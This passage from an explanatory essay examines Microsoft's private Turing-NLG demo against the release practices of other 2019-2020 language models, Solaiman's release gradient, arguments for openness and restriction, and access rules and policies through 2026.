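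The main argument for a private demo is that the developer can undo it. Brundage called releasing the full GPT-2 "irreversible", and the same was true of every earlier stage. Microsoft could have shut down its demo in minutes. Being able to withdraw access matters more for a model that has eleven times as many parameters as GPT-2 and whose risks nobody outside the company had measured.

A demo can also give the developer better feedback. OpenAI had to search for misuse from the outside, whereas a company that runs the model itself can record every prompt and reply, fix problems and quickly test again. But a few invited academics are unlikely to behave like spammers or propagandists. Microsoft could have learned a good deal from them about T-NLG's errors and offensive output, though much less about how the public would use it.

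## Where does Turing-NLG stand in the early norms for publishing large models?

In 2019 and 2020 there was no common rule for releasing large language models, so Microsoft broke none by limiting Turing-NLG to a private demo. Each developer decided for itself who could use a new model, and the same company might release one model publicly and withhold the next. Turing-NLG was among the more restricted models of the period, and Microsoft explained the restriction less than most developers who limited access.

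### What other developers released

On 3 February 2020, a week before the T-NLG announcement, Jack Clark noted in the newsletter *Import AI* that developers were releasing language models in quite different ways. He compared the releases of GPT-2, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, Google's Meena and Microsoft's chatbot model DialoGPT. Clark was OpenAI's policy director and had worked on the release of GPT-2.

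NVIDIA had released Megatron-LM's training software, which Microsoft used to split T-NLG across GPUs, but not the weights of the 8.3-billion-parameter model. Clark was wrong to write that NVIDIA had released no part of Megatron-LM.

Microsoft had released DialoGPT three months before T-NLG. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe training the model on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, after removing forums likely to contain offensive content and replies with blocklisted words. They released the training code and the weights in three sizes, up to 762 million parameters, but not the decoder, the program that picks each word from the model's predictions. They wrote in a footnote that they could not release it "owing to occasional toxic outputs". They also ran an invitation-only demo with toxicity controls.

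The missing decoder was a small obstacle. The project page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), links to decoders that outsiders had written, including one that is ten lines long. Microsoft also listed some on the code's download page in an update dated 01/06/2020 (probably 6 January). Clark interpreted the omission as an attempt to limit opportunistic misuse, although the footnote mentions only toxic output.

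Microsoft told the public about DialoGPT's offensive output and released the model's weights partly so that researchers could study the problem. It did neither with T-NLG, perhaps only because the two models came from different parts of the company.

Google was also inconsistent about releasing its models. In October 2019 it published T5, which had 11 billion parameters, and released the weights, code and training data. *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (Roberts and Raffel, 2020) said this was to let others reproduce and extend the results. But Google withheld Meena, a chatbot less than a quarter of T5's size. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) said Google would not yet offer an external research demo because of safety and bias challenges.

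They added that Google might release Meena's weights in the coming months. This seems backwards, since weights give outsiders far more power than a demo does. This may be because people blame a company for what its own demo produces, which Majumder also worried about with T-NLG.

Facebook released a larger chatbot, the 9.4-billion-parameter Blender, in full on 29 April 2020. Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020) argued that progress depends on reproducibility and that researchers need the models themselves to reliably learn what the models can do. The company admitted that Blender sometimes contradicted itself or made up facts, and it was still working on better filters for harmful language.

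Facebook's tests of Blender show how withholding a model limits other researchers. When Google evaluated Meena, it had people hold about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots, including DialoGPT. Google had withheld Meena, so Facebook could not collect new conversations with it and instead compared Blender with about 100 that Google had published. 75% of evaluators said they would rather have a long conversation with Blender, but nobody outside Google could check the result with new conversations with Meena.

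In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, at first in a private beta. OpenAI (2020) said it was not releasing the weights because API sales would help pay for its research, few organizations could afford to run such large models themselves, and an API would let it respond to misuse. Developers had to pass a review before launching a product, which covered who would use the product and how freely they could generate text.

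OpenAI also set up an access program for academics. It started with very few researchers and had tens of thousands of applicants by September, so most academics were probably no better off than with T-NLG. But they could at least apply, and OpenAI told them it was prioritizing research on fairness and representation.

| Model | Parameters | What outsiders could get at first | Reason given for limits |
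|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (2019) | 8.3 billion | Training software | None that Clark mentions |
| T5 (October 2019) | 11 billion | Weights, code and data | No limits |
| DialoGPT (November 2019) | Up to 762 million | Weights and training code, but no decoder; a demo by invitation | Toxic outputs |
| Meena (January 2020) | 2.6 billion | Sample conversations | Safety and bias |
| T-NLG (February 2020) | 17 billion | A demo by invitation | None for excluding others |
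| Blender (April 2020) | 9.4 billion | Weights and code | No limits |
| GPT-3 (June 2020) | 175 billion | An API, by application | Funding, running costs and misuse |

### T-NLG on Solaiman's scale

Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2, later proposed a scale for comparing releases. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lists six levels, from most closed to most open:

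- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, though the developer may announce that it exists.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases the system in steps.
- **Hosted:** people use the model through an interface on the developer's servers.
- **API:** people get API access, sometimes with the option to retrain the model.
- **Downloadable:** people can get the weights, but the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
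- **Fully open:** people can download everything, including the training data.

A developer can also gate hosted, API or downloadable access, which means choosing who gets it.

Microsoft hosted T-NLG's demo and restricted who could use it, so the model was fully closed to almost everyone outside the company. Classifying it only as hosted access makes it look more available than it was, because Solaiman's examples of that level include ChatGPT, which anyone could sign up for.

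The scale also wrongly ranks staged release as more closed than hosted access. This would make GPT-2 a more closed release than T-NLG, even though anyone could download a small GPT-2 from the first day. Staging describes how access changes over time, so it doesn't fit on a scale that otherwise describes what people can do at a given moment.

Solaiman does not mention T-NLG in the text. Microsoft appears in the chart key, but the entry could refer to T-NLG, its 530-billion-parameter successor or some other model.

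### Fewer open releases after GPT-2

Solaiman found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. T-NLG fits this pattern, but T5 and Blender don't, so release practices in early 2020 were still mixed. Across text, images and other media, the sharp rise in closed systems came after 2021.

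None of this shows that GPT-2 caused the change. Solaiman suggests that more powerful models may need more careful safeguards, and also points to how many large companies had become able to build them. Companies were also turning language models into products, which gave them a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) complained that large language models had become "things people train and publish about, but do not actually release". They belonged to EleutherAI, a decentralized research collective, and included Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to release a copy of GPT-2.

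EleutherAI's researchers knew of dozens of large language models, but of only a handful of public releases bigger than GPT-2, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They counted only models that continue a text, as GPT-2 and T-NLG do, which excludes T5. One of the public models, Megatron-11B, was of little use to them because they could not get the released code to work. EleutherAI then released its own model, with 20 billion parameters. As far as its researchers knew, it was the largest of its kind that anyone could download, so the public had probably gone about two years without such a model as large as T-NLG.

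### Arguments for openness and restriction

Black and colleagues argued that ethics and safety researchers outside the big companies need access to large models, and listed papers that earlier public releases had made possible. Their argument is hard to dispute, especially since the T-NLG demo does not seem to have led to any published assessment.

Their other main argument is weaker. They wrote that the companies and governments that can afford to train large models are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with them. That is probably true of any one individual, but a public release reaches all individuals at once, including organized scammers, and does nothing to restrain the companies and governments. The argument shows that withholding a model is not enough to prevent harm, but not that it is useless.

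Solaiman's case for openness is more about power. When a few large companies control the models, they also decide what output is acceptable for people in very different cultures, and the people most affected rarely work at those companies.

OpenAI's main argument for restricting GPT-3 was that it could not predict what people would do with the model, so it preferred to start with limited access and broaden it over time. Solaiman also notes that people who download a model can more easily disable its safety controls. But restrictions can fail too. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

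A public demo can be a reasonable compromise, because many people look for flaws and the developer can still switch it off. Meta tried this in November 2022 with its language model Galactica, and took the demo down within three days, after the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. The demo was quite successful as a test, since the flaws came out almost immediately, but it also brought the kind of publicity Majumder had feared for T-NLG.

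Researchers disagreed about how developers should publish their work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, conducted in September and October 2019, before Microsoft announced T-NLG and OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Of the respondents, 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of research before publishing it. While 84% thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought the same of the trained model.

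Microsoft shared a high-level description of T-NLG, so it met the one demand that nearly all respondents agreed on. Most accepted that a developer may sometimes withhold a model, though many may have expected it to give a good reason. The figures are also rough. Only 17% of the 3,030 researchers contacted took part, and each rated three of seven aspects of research, so the 22% probably comes from no more than about 225 people.

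### Proposals for shared rules

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the two conferences in the survey, began requiring authors to submit a statement on the impact of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds. Such a rule could not have affected T-NLG, because Microsoft announced the model in a blog post.

In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, published broader guidance. The group recommended that researchers discuss the possible consequences of their work in their papers, and that research leaders review those consequences earlier in a project. If Microsoft had already been taking these steps in February 2020, its announcement would probably have mentioned the offensive output that Majumder described six weeks later.

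The same year, a Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, suggested that an independent board could choose a model's early users. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) This would have addressed the main weakness of the T-NLG demo as a test, which was that Microsoft picked the testers in private. A company that does this can avoid its likely critics. But such a board depends on developers' cooperation, since it cannot give anyone a model that the developer refuses to share.

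In 2022 Liang, Bommasani, Creel and Reich, also at Stanford, called for the research community to develop norms for releasing these models, instead of leaving each developer to set its own policy. A year later, Solaiman wrote that there was still no overarching standard for responsible release and no body to set one.

### Did T-NLG influence later releases?

There is no good evidence that the private demo influenced any other developer. OpenAI also opened its API to selected users four months later, but it compared the API with GPT-2 and did not mention T-NLG. In a later comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI again attributed the choice to its experience with GPT-2. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so people at the two companies may well have discussed T-NLG, but that is speculation.

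The influence of the software that Microsoft released on the same day is much easier to show. EleutherAI trained its 20-billion-parameter model with code based on DeepSpeed and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, and used ZeRO to save memory. The training run covered about 470 billion tokens on 96 GPUs. By the same rough rule as for T-NLG, it took about 5.7 × 10²² operations, three and a half times as many as T-NLG. Microsoft's software had therefore helped outsiders build a freely available model larger than T-NLG, which Microsoft kept private.

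### Access rules in 2025 and 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires some developers to publish information about their models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 6,000 times T-NLG's training computation and about 300 times GPT-3's. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model they deploy, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

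The law does not require developers to give anyone access or to justify excluding people. It also does not define deployment to include sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation, so a demo for "initial testing and feedback" might not trigger a report even if the model were large enough.

Microsoft has also adopted a written policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025), which requires it to check its most capable models for dangerous abilities in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. The company has committed to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The offensive text that worried Majumder is outside these three areas.

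The US government now also has a say in who gets access to models. Lawfare described the new arrangement in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No one has reported that a government agency played a comparable role in the T-NLG decision.

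Some developers may stop releasing their strongest models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal-only use would also give outside researchers even less access than the T-NLG demo did, and if a company did not announce the model, they would not know to ask for access.
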